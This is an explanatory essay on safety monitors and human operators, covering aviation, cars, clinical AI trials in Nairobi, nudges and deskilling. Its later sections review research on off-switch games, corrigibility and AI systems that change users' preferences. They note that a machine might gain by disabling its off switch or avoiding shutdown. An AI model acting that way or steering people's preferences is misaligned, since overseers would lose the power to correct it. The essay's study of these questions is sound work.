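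Less harmful actions can partly make up for worse sensing, and better sensing can partly make up for more harmful actions. Many cars have cheaper sensors than any airliner, but automatic braking has a good record because a needless brake rarely hurts anyone. MCAS measured something definite, but its repeated pushes added up, and the pilots had to work out what was happening while the aircraft dived. An action that can destroy the aircraft needs far better sensing. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations* gives the usual target in civil aviation as about one catastrophic fault in a billion, whereas the imaginary monitor gave a false alarm every 10,000 hours.

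Learned software makes redundancy harder to achieve. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* notes that AI can fail in unfamiliar ways, so adding copies may not help. Two neural networks trained on the same pictures are likely to make the same mistakes, just as two cameras miss the same pedestrian in the dark. Many cars already use machine learning to recognise pedestrians, so their record is better evidence about learned monitors than the F-16's. But a car combines the recognition with a distance and a speed, which engineers can check separately.

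### From obstacles to judgements

Strom and colleagues (2010) ran a randomised trial in two Philadelphia hospitals of a computer system that almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that can make its effect dangerously strong. The system followed a fixed rule and did not learn. Doctors dropped the order after 57 per cent of the blocks, compared with 14 per cent of the corresponding cases among colleagues under the usual arrangement. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

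The software correctly detected a real interaction between the drugs, but it couldn't determine whether this patient needed both anyway. A block may also last a while, leaving a patient without an antibiotic until somebody sorts out the order. Results from automatic car braking apply better to simple slips, such as a dose ten times too high, where the doctor almost certainly didn't mean it and can quickly confirm the order if they did.

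The base-rate problem is worse for monitors that judge intentions. Suppose one person in 100,000 who picks up a gun at a shooting range plans a massacre, and a monitor correctly flags 90 per cent of such people and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag about 1,000 harmless people for each would-be killer. That might still be acceptable if the monitor only stopped the gun from firing at a range, but locking the gun of someone defending their life at home would do far more harm.

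The error rate would also be hard to measure. After a car brakes, engineers can check the recording to see whether anything was in the road, but when a monitor locks a gun because its owner seems about to commit murder, there may be no way to learn what the owner would have done. The monitor's makers could test it on actors or old recordings, but people who know they are being monitored may behave differently. They could also run the monitor without letting it act and compare its predictions with what happened. For a crime as rare as a mass shooting, that would require an enormous number of users, and the monitor would have to leave the gun unlocked during any real attack.

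## Whether influence works, and what it does to the operator

A monitor that can't tell whether a doctor's order is a slip or a considered choice can leave the order alone and try to change the doctor's mind. Whether this works depends on whether one measures the operator's immediate behaviour, the final result, or the operator's skill and judgement. An alarm may get a drowsy lorry driver to open his eyes, but it may or may not prevent a crash. After a year of alarms, he may also have become better or worse at noticing his own tiredness.

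A monitor can succeed on one of these and fail on another. For *Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems* (2011), Sayer and colleagues lent 108 American drivers cars with several crash warnings, including one for drifting out of lane. Lane departures fell from 14.6 to 7.6 per 100 miles once the warnings were on. Yet PARTS found no significant reduction in crashes from lane warnings alone. Both results can be right, because nearly all drifts end harmlessly, and the few drivers who would have crashed may be asleep or have switched the warning off.

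### A second opinion in Nairobi

The closest test of an AI monitor that influences skilled operators comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship and treat everything from colds to heart disease. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called AI Consult that reviews the clinicians' work in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes an important field of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medication, the tool sends the notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o.

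The answer comes back in about three seconds as a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concern. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician can open or ignore, and red shows a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician still makes every decision, so this is over-the-loop influence, although the red pop-up forces a pause.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covers 20,589 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 18,990 visits to 49 clinicians without it. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, graded the records of 5,666 visits picked at random. The table gives the relative reduction in errors, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

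| Type of error | First month | Main period, from 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

In the main period, the tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits. Together with the relative reduction, this implies that the share of visits in which the panel found a treatment error fell from roughly 57 to 49 per cent.

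The first month was disappointing because clinicians often didn't act on the alerts. Penda also ran the AI silently for clinicians without the tool, which shows how often they would have ended a visit with a red alert unresolved. At first the rate was 35 to 40 per cent of visits in both groups. Penda then coached clinicians, appointed colleagues to promote the tool, and told each clinician how their rate ranked against their peers'. The rate fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent among the others.

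The change was therefore partly due to managers and a score, not just the model. Their share is hard to estimate because Penda also fixed slow software and adjusted the alerts during the first month, and the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap.

There were signs of learning too. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the AI's first response to any part of the record was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent. Among those without it, the share stayed at 45 to 50 per cent. Those with the tool were apparently avoiding some mistakes before the AI could point them out. But they may partly have learned what to type to keep the light green, and nobody tested them with the tool switched off.

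The panel's grades have a similar weakness, because the doctors saw only the written record and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes. Two doctors who graded the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance. OpenAI also paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

Benefits to patients were less clear. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group. This difference was not statistically significant, and about 60 per cent of patients could not be reached or did not answer. Visits with the tool also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0.

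Two deaths show the tool's potential and its limits. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who had no access to the tool. The AI, running silently, had flagged the need for a closer heart and lung examination. An infant with low oxygen died in the group whose clinicians had the tool, even though the AI had recommended giving oxygen. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen the alerts, which did not appear reliably in the early weeks.

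### The trial that counted patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial at Penda, with patients' health as the main outcome. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics, and the analysis covered 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher.

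The adjustment can reverse the direction of the result because the two groups' patients were spread differently across clinics. Suppose treatment fails for 1 per cent of patients at one clinic and 4 per cent at another, and the AI cuts both rates by a fifth. If the AI group sees 40 per cent of its patients at the second clinic and the control group only 20 per cent, the overall failure rate is 1.76 per cent with the AI and 1.6 per cent without it. The real trial was also uneven, with 329 patients at one clinic seeing a clinician with the AI and only 24 seeing one without it. Still, a result that changes direction with the adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit.

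Failures were also too rare for a trial of this size to detect a meaningful difference. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR, in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, that this would take about 139,000 people, which is close to what the standard sample-size formula gives for detecting a fall from 2.0 to 1.8 per cent. The results make a large benefit unlikely but don't rule out a modest one. The model tested is now old, and Agweyu and colleagues describe the result as a benchmark for its time.

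The effect on clinicians' work was clearer. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes higher in the AI group. NPR describes a four-month-old boy whose clinician, Vyonne Njeri, thought he just had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she finds about half the AI's recommendations helpful.

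The trial also provides rare evidence of what is gained and lost by leaving the decision to a person. The experts examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. They therefore ignored at least 150 good recommendations, even if the 232 included all 82 that were neutral, unsafe or inappropriate.

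If the software had carried out all 1,000 recommendations by itself, it would have added at most 42 bad decisions and at least 150 good ones. On these figures, it would have done better unless a bad decision does more than about three and a half times as much harm as a good one prevents. That may well be the case, because the wrong drug can kill an infant, while a missing follow-up appointment often does no harm. The experts also judged the advice from the record, whereas a clinician can see when a patient looks much sicker or healthier than the notes suggest. Much of the AI's good advice also involved tasks only a person could do, such as listening to a baby's heart.

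### Why clinicians dismiss alerts

Doctors dismiss most of the older, rule-based warnings about drugs. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians dismissed 46 to 96 per cent of alerts. The studies' reviewers judged 29 to 100 per cent of the dismissals appropriate. Often the patient had already taken the drug safely, or the doctor planned to watch for side effects.

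A high dismissal rate can mean that doctors are careless or that the alerts are useless. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examines 24,849 alerts about drug interactions in American primary care. The practices had already removed many unimportant alerts, and doctors accepted 40 per cent of the rest. Reviewers judged 68 per cent of a sample of dismissals appropriate. If that share held for all dismissals, doctors rightly dismissed 41 of every 100 alerts and wrongly dismissed 19. The sample came from the doctors who dismissed alerts most often, so the true figures may differ.

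At another hospital, reviewers looked at 382 alerts for the 20 drugs whose warnings doctors dismissed especially often. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports that only 7.3 per cent were clinically relevant. Ignoring any one alert like these is sensible, but *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians who ignore them out of habit also miss the true ones. These studies don't measure how fast the habit forms.

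### The dispute over nudges

The evidence on nudges comes mainly from ordinary people choosing food, savings plans or energy suppliers, not from people operating machines. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) pooled more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. At that size, about 67 per cent of people who receive a nudge score above the average of those who don't, compared with 50 per cent if nudges had no effect.

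However, studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, so the published average can be impressive even when the true effect is zero. In a trial with 50 people in each group, chance alone typically moves the result by about 0.2 standard deviations, so an effect has to exceed about 0.39 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If journals published only the significant positive results from such trials, a nudge that did nothing would appear to have an effect of at least that size.

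*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same studies with a method that averages several models of publication bias. The estimated effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04, with a range from 0 to 0.14. The data were about equally probable whether or not nudges have an average effect, so the reanalysis leaves that question open.

The evidence differs by type of nudge. For nudges that provide information, the data were about 34 times as probable if there is no average effect as if there is one. The evidence also went against an average effect for "assistance", a category that includes reminders. It was inconclusive for changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults. A default rest stop in a navigation system may therefore influence a driver more than a displayed fact about tiredness. Maier and colleagues also found that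 effects vary widely, so some nudges may work even where the average one does not. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) likewise argue in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* that researchers need to find out under what conditions nudges help.

Government trials avoid much of the problem because researchers can get the complete record, including the failures. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, collected all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two large American "nudge units". These nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

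Even 1.4 points may be slightly too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, found statistical signs that nudges that backfired are missing from the government results as well, though they call the evidence suggestive but not conclusive. A complete list of trials doesn't prevent such gaps if researchers can choose which outcomes to report from each trial.

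A gain of one percentage point justifies adding a sentence to a letter sent to a million people, but it is poor protection against a driver falling asleep.

Results for professionals look better, but they are uncertain. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* pools 37 studies of nudges to get clinicians to discuss treatment goals with patients. The nudges roughly quadrupled the odds of such a conversation. But none of the randomised trials had a low risk of bias, and the results varied so much that a new nudge could plausibly cut the odds by more than half or multiply them by 47.

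### Nudges that people know about

Yeung suggested that disclosing a nudge might weaken it. If so, operators would have to choose between an honest monitor and an effective one. The experiments so far are mostly reassuring. *Warning: You are about to be nudged* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) asked people to fill in a form about their end-of-life care with one option already selected, either prolonging life or keeping the patient comfortable. The default influenced people's choices even when the researchers told them about it in advance.

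*Emotion Beyond Bias* likewise summarises later research as showing that disclosing a nudge makes little difference to its effect, but that nudges work better when the person already wants the option they favour. A monitor that suggests a rest to a driver who wants to get home alive should therefore work better than one meant to keep him working. The finding also supports Susser and colleagues' view that notice alone is not enough, since the nudge still works after people have read the notice.

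Participants in these experiments were told about only one default in one choice. A driver who learns that his monitor makes him feel guilty because guilt works on him might react quite differently.

### Warnings in the cab

In *The relative importance of real-time in-cab and external feedback in managing fatigue*, Fitzharris, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied a real version of the lorry camera, used in Australia, that detects drowsiness from the driver's eyelids. At first, the system recorded drowsy episodes without warning anyone. Warning drivers with sounds and vibrations in the cab then cut the rate of episodes by 66 per cent. When the company also contacted drivers after a confirmed episode, the reduction reached 95 per cent.

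As at Penda, the machine's message had more effect when a manager backed it. But the researchers compared one period with another, without a concurrent control group, and counted drowsy episodes instead of crashes. One of them worked for a company that makes such cameras. Some drivers may have started resting more, and others may have learned what the camera recognises.

People can satisfy an attention monitor without paying attention. In 2024, researchers at the IIHS reported on 14 people who used Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires a watchful driver. Over about 12,000 miles, the drivers triggered 3,858 reminders to pay attention, and they learned to respond before the warnings escalated. The lead researcher, Alexandra Mueller, concluded that reminders change behaviour very effectively, but that carmakers need better safeguards to ensure drivers are actually more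 attentive.

A trial of speed assistance separated the effects of information and incentives more clearly. In *Pay as You Speed*, Lahrmann, Agerholm and colleagues (2012) fitted equipment to the cars of 153 Danish drivers. Some heard a warning when they exceeded the limit, some could lose part of an insurance discount, and some had both. Each method reduced speeding, and the warning worked better than the discount. The effect lasted until the researchers turned the equipment off, and then drivers went back to speeding as much as before.

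The warning influences the operator's choice when it sounds, but it does not train the operator to choose the same way without it. The lack of a lasting effect makes no practical difference if the warning stays on for the life of the car, but it is evidence against the idea that operators who hear enough warnings will stop needing them.

European law now requires both kinds of warning. All new cars sold in the EU have had to include speed assistance since July 2024, and since July 2026 they must also warn distracted drivers. The distraction system must react when a driver looks down, for example at a phone, for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for six seconds at lower speeds. In 3.5 seconds a car covers about 49 metres at 50 km/h and about 126 metres at 130 km/h, so the warning shortens a long distraction but often comes too late for a sudden hazard. The law also forbids the system to keep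 the data or pass them on, which avoids some of the harm from surveillance but rules out the contact with managers that strengthened the Australian warnings.

The rule is too new for anyone to know its effect on crashes. The gap between lane departures and lane crashes is a reason not to infer that effect from how often drivers look up.

### Skill when the monitor is off

The best-known evidence that influence can reduce skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark suspected growths on the live video, and the doctor decides whether to remove them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without the AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. All 19 doctors were experienced.

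Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. After it was introduced, doctors working without it found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. The difference of six percentage points was statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. One explanation is that doctors who get used to watching for the software's marks search less carefully when there are none.

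The study was observational, however, and other things changed. The centres performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with the AI, so doctors may have been busier or more tired. Patients were not randomly assigned to examinations with the AI, and doctors may have used it for particular kinds of patient. The biggest problem for the deskilling explanation is that even with the AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than before it was introduced. Unless the software was useless, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed too. The study is a good reason to test for loss of skill but does not establish how large the loss is.

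If the loss is real, whether it matters depends on how often the monitor is available. Let $g$ be the gain in performance when it is on, $l$ the loss of unaided performance when it is off, and $A$ the share of work for which it is on. The monitor improves performance overall when

$$A g > (1-A)\, l, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad A > \frac{l}{g+l}.$$

Hassan and colleagues (2023) pooled 21 randomised trials of colonoscopy software and found that it raised detection from about 36 to 44 per cent of patients. If detection falls 6 points below its original level when the software is off, the software has to be on for more than 43 per cent of examinations to raise detection overall. A system that helps on average can still lead to disaster if it fails when the operator most needs to be alert, as a lorry's camera may in fog.

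Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied a related difficulty in automation called the out-of-the-loop performance problem. People who have let a machine do a task are slow or clumsy when they have to take over again. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* traces the worry to Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that the better the automation, the less practice the operator gets for when it fails. Operators lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening around them, as well as skill.

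In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task in which a computer either advised them or made the decisions. When the computer had been doing more of the work, people took longer to decide after it failed and understood the situation less well. This supports influencing operators rather than taking over from them, because an operator who still makes each decision stays active. But a warning can still lead an operator to wait passively instead of searching, which may be what happened to the doctors in Poland.

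*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) describes a simulator test of 16 airline pilots with the automation switched off. Their ability to handle the aircraft was mostly intact, even when they had practised little, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments. A monitor that takes over an operator's thinking may therefore do more lasting harm to their skills than one that only takes over steering.

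### Working under a monitor

*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) pooled 94 samples with more than 23,000 people and found no improvement in performance from monitoring. The correlation between monitoring and performance was −0.01, and the correlation with stress was 0.11. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) found nearly the same correlations in 70 samples, many of which probably overlap with the first set. It also found slightly lower job satisfaction and slightly more misconduct among monitored workers.

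A correlation of 0.11 is small, accounting for about 1 per cent of the variation in stress. Across a whole workforce, that may still be a lot of added stress for a system that produces no measurable gain.

These averages seem to conflict with the results from the Australian lorries and the Nairobi clinics, where monitoring changed what people did. This may be because both systems alerted operators to a specific problem while they could still fix it, whereas much electronic monitoring just counts calls or keystrokes for a manager. The meta-analyses don't confirm this explanation, since Ravid and colleagues found no type of monitoring that reliably raised performance. They did find that workers had better attitudes towards monitoring that was transparent and less invasive. Neither the Australian study nor the Penda trials measured stress, so the effect of these systems on operators' stress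 is unknown.

### Designing against three failures

An operator can ignore a monitor, obey it blindly or come to depend on it. Fixing the first problem can make the second worse, because anything that makes people follow good advice more often tends to make them follow bad advice more often too.

Sending fewer alerts is the best-supported way to stop operators from ignoring them. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a hospital where clinicians received 48 alerts per admission, 92 per cent of them insignificant. A redesign cut the number of alerts by 75 per cent, and clinicians accepted the system more readily. If all the discarded alerts were insignificant, the share that were significant rose from one in twelve to about one in three.

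Ranking alerts by severity also helps. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two American hospitals whose alerts drew on the same information about drug interactions. Doctors accepted 29 per cent of alerts at the hospital that ranked them and 10 per cent at the one that did not. For the most severe alerts the figures were 100 and 34 per cent, but the hospital that ranked alerts also blocked those orders outright, so that result is evidence for intervention.

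Timing also matters. Penda first considered checking the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and were embarrassed to change it, so Penda moved the check to when clinicians finished each part of the record.

Blindly following a monitor is the more dangerous failure when the monitor is usually right. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience got about 80 per cent right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20 per cent right and the most experienced about 45 per cent. Although the radiologists could see the X-rays themselves, leaving the decision to them removed only part of the machine's error.

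It helps to have people decide before they see an AI's advice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that people agree with an AI more readily if they see its answer before forming their own. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making 199 people think first, such as asking for their own answer or making them wait for the AI's. These designs reduced the tendency to accept wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which is a problem if operators can switch the monitor off. The method also works better for writing a prescription than for correcting a skid, when the driver has no time to decide twice.

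AI Consult already works roughly this way, since clinicians write down a diagnosis before the AI comments on it. The colonoscopy software marks a growth while the doctor is still looking. This difference may explain why the clinicians using AI Consult seemed to learn while the doctors using the colonoscopy software seemed to lose skill, but the two studies differ in so many other ways that only a direct comparison could show whether it does.

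Regular practice without help is the obvious protection against dependence, though there is more evidence that dependence occurs than that any particular practice schedule prevents it. Employers can measure how much skill has been lost. Penda's silent mode records what the AI would have flagged without showing it, so a clinic could hide the yellow alerts on a few randomly chosen days a month, keep the red ones visible, and see whether clinicians make more mistakes than they did before the tool arrived. For lorry drivers, it would be safer to switch the warnings off in a simulator.

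## Whose aims the monitor serves, and whether people can correct it

An employer that wants to know how a monitor has changed its drivers' behaviour can test them with the warnings off. Drivers have more to lose from a bad monitor, but they usually can't order such a test. During a shift, a driver is also often the only person who could notice and correct mistakes by the monitor that judges his driving.

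Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In their example, a delivery company sets goals for cost and punctuality and chooses the routes, while each driver sets smaller goals, such as how to drive the route and which parcels to unload at each stop. The company is in control only if the drivers' goals fit its own. A driver can fully control the lorry and have no control over the schedule, so whether somebody is in control depends on whose goals are in question and at what level.

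A monitor can therefore increase the company's control and reduce the driver's without having any goals of its own. Chin and colleagues stress that people can lose control even when no AI gains it. They say that, besides a working control loop, people need the ability to change their goals, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and lower-level goals that stay in line with higher ones. A driver who loses points for stopping to rest can no longer freely change his goals. If he gets forty messages in a shift and can only cancel them one at a time, he also lacks the capacity to deal with them.

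Chin and colleagues also point out that the driver did not design the lorry's brakes and can only check them, use them and report faults. He can do even less with a monitor, because he can test the brakes in the yard but not the threshold at which the monitor intervenes.

### When a machine should defer

Even a machine that shares a person's aims may have reason to ignore that person's commands. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple version of this problem. A robot can act at once without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow or stop it. The robot and the human receive the same payoff, which is $U$ if the action goes ahead and zero if it doesn't. The human knows $U$, but the robot knows only how probable its different values are.

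In the lorry, the proposed action might be to steer back into lane. Say this is worth +1 with probability 0.6, because the driver is drifting, and −2 with probability 0.4, because he is making room for a stranded car. Acting without asking has an expected value of

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 2 = -0.2,$$

and doing nothing is worth zero. If the driver is a perfect judge, he allows the good corrections and stops the bad ones, so deferring to him is worth 0.6. The machine serves their shared aim best by deferring.

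Real drivers make mistakes. If the driver makes the wrong choice with probability $e$ in either case, deferring is worth

$$0.6(1-e) - 0.8e = 0.6 - 1.4e,$$

which is better than doing nothing as long as $e$ is below about 0.43. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider people who err less when more is at stake. In their model, the person allows the action with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where $e$ is now the usual mathematical constant and a larger $\beta$ means worse judgement. With $\beta = 1$, the driver allows 73 per cent of the good corrections but only 12 per cent of the bad ones, and deferring is worth about 0.34.

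A more confident machine has less reason to defer. If steering back is right with probability 0.9, acting at once is worth 0.7 and deferring is worth $0.9 - 1.1e$, so the machine should defer only if the driver errs less than 18 per cent of the time. At a probability of 0.99, the limit falls to about 2 per cent. This is reasonable if the confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not give the toddler an off switch. But a machine that is confidently wrong will override people when they most need to correct it. Making every machine very unsure would leave it of little use, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions the machine can choose from.

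A sleeping driver's case differs from the toddler's if the correction goes ahead unless the driver cancels it, as on the F-16, because he then gets the correction he needs without having to respond.

The game also assumes that the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about the payoff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources, a machine might do better by disabling its off switch, gathering the information and then deciding for itself. A lorry's monitor has cameras, so it does not fit the assumption. Most monitors in vehicles today follow rules that engineers fixed in advance and do not plan how to avoid being switched off. For these, the game is mainly useful for deciding when the driver should be able to cancel the monitor's action. With a monitor that can plan, designers would also need to consider that it might try to avoid being switched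 off.

### When each side has information the other lacks

The stranded car is visible to the driver and missing from the camera's picture, while the camera may detect drooping eyelids that the driver hasn't noticed. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, extended the game to cases like this. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and the AI assistant knows which version the deletion code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

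| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 2.0 should agree, and a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because for them running the code is worth −1 on average. The average payoff is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, because the user then knows which code the question is about. So even when the user is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's aims, under the best plan the assistant acts without asking half the time.

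Garber and colleagues prove that one party can safely decide alone if it has all the relevant information the other has, or if the other can pass on everything it has observed. When neither condition holds, giving the human more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often under the best joint plan. Letting them communicate a limited amount can have the same effect. More communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, so a lane-keeping system should still take account of the driver's indicator, but this may not leave the driver with more of the decisions.

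The plan with the highest average payoff may also be harder to correct. A regulator could reasonably prefer the plan with a payoff of 1, in which the user approves every deletion, to the plan with a payoff of 1.75. The drawback is that people can't check everything. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats the problem as one of deciding when to use limited human attention. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) also gives each side private information, the human about what she wants and the AI about how good its proposal is, and each has to decide whether to rely on the other.

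### A wrong model of the driver

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated robots that take orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. One robot obeys every order, while another infers the person's preferences from the orders and does whatever best serves those preferences. The second robot does better on average if its model of the person is right, because it can ignore mistaken orders.

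The advantage can reverse if the model leaves out something the person cares about. A monitor that considers only lane position and arrival time cannot represent a driver's wish to leave room for a stranded car, so it treats steering away from the car as an error. In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. Adding irrelevant features did much less damage. It made the robot more obedient, but the robot still did better than one that obeyed blindly. Designers who are unsure what matters to drivers should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

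Milli and colleagues also propose a check for missing features. The robot obeys the first few orders (ten in their simulation). For each one, it works out which preferences would best explain that order alone, and tests whether a person with those preferences would have given it. If the model is complete, the answer is nearly always yes. If the answer is often no, the robot keeps obeying. When features were missing, this robot did better than one that inferred preferences without the check, and it did just as well when none were missing.

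The preferences in these simulations were random numbers, so the results don't show how often real monitors leave out something important. But a carmaker could apply the same idea by running a monitor silently on thousands of ordinary trips. If the monitor keeps classifying safe, deliberate steering as a mistake, it isn't ready to override drivers. Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

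*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that programming errors can remove a machine's reason to follow even a shutdown command. In designs like the off-switch game, the machine treats the command only as evidence of what the human wants. If the programmers gave zero probability to the machine's plan being harmful, no evidence can raise that probability. Carey argues for considering designs that need only one small, verified part to work correctly. The two switches that could stop MCAS on the 737 MAX were something like this, though they could not undo what it had already done to the aircraft.

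*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) sets out goals for an AI that accepts correction, and proves a limit on how far a learned version can depart from them. The limit grows in proportion to the errors in the AI's learned goals and in its pursuit of them, so the guarantee weakens as the model gets worse. Designers can lower the limit by choosing wider safety margins.

### Gaining by changing the operator

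The off-switch game treats the human's preferences as fixed, but months of messages can change them. After an intervention, a log can show that the driver commanded $u$ and the lorry carried out $v$, and anyone can compare the two. Influence also changes $h$, the way the driver responds, and with it his sense of what is normal and what is worth a complaint. This makes influence harder to correct, because the person who would report the problem may no longer think there is one.

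A system can steer people without anyone intending it to. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) starts with a program that predicts what users will click. The program can score better by predicting well or by making users more predictable. Changing people's behaviour is not always bad. The paper gives the example of a collision alert, whose predictions should turn out false because drivers respond to them. The change is harmful when it improves the score but not what the designers cared about.

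Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learning program does not act on it even though doing so would improve its results. To test for this, they had programs predict random numbers whose average was zero, so that zero was the best prediction. A program could also make later numbers easier to predict by making a worse prediction now. Ordinary learning programs did not do this. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained several programs side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With the outer loop, programs often learned to make worse predictions now so that later numbers would be easier to predict, even though the scoring rule was the same.

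A supplier could build the same outer loop without noticing. If it tries ten versions of a monitor on ten fleets and keeps the one drivers rate highest after three months, it selects for whatever raised the ratings, which may include making drivers less critical. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving programs between copies of the environment, so that none stayed long enough to benefit from changes it caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in a simulation of news recommendation.

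Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which version of a person an AI should serve. In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would turn him into someone who does. Showing him the first one is worth −100 by his present preferences, and each later one is worth +100 by his new preferences. If doing nothing is worth zero, $n$ rounds of conspiracy theories are worth

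$$-100 + 100(n-1) = 100(n-2),$$

so an AI that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him whenever there are more than two rounds. Judging everything by his original preferences would avoid this, but it has the opposite fault. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the AI starts, the AI will keep him that way.

The same choice arises with a driver who asks for strict rest reminders in January and wants them off in March. He may have learned to judge his own tiredness, or the monitor may have made him complacent. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining the AI's aim and find that each either allows influence people would object to or makes the AI so cautious that it is often useless. Planning over a shorter period reduces some incentives to change people but can create others.

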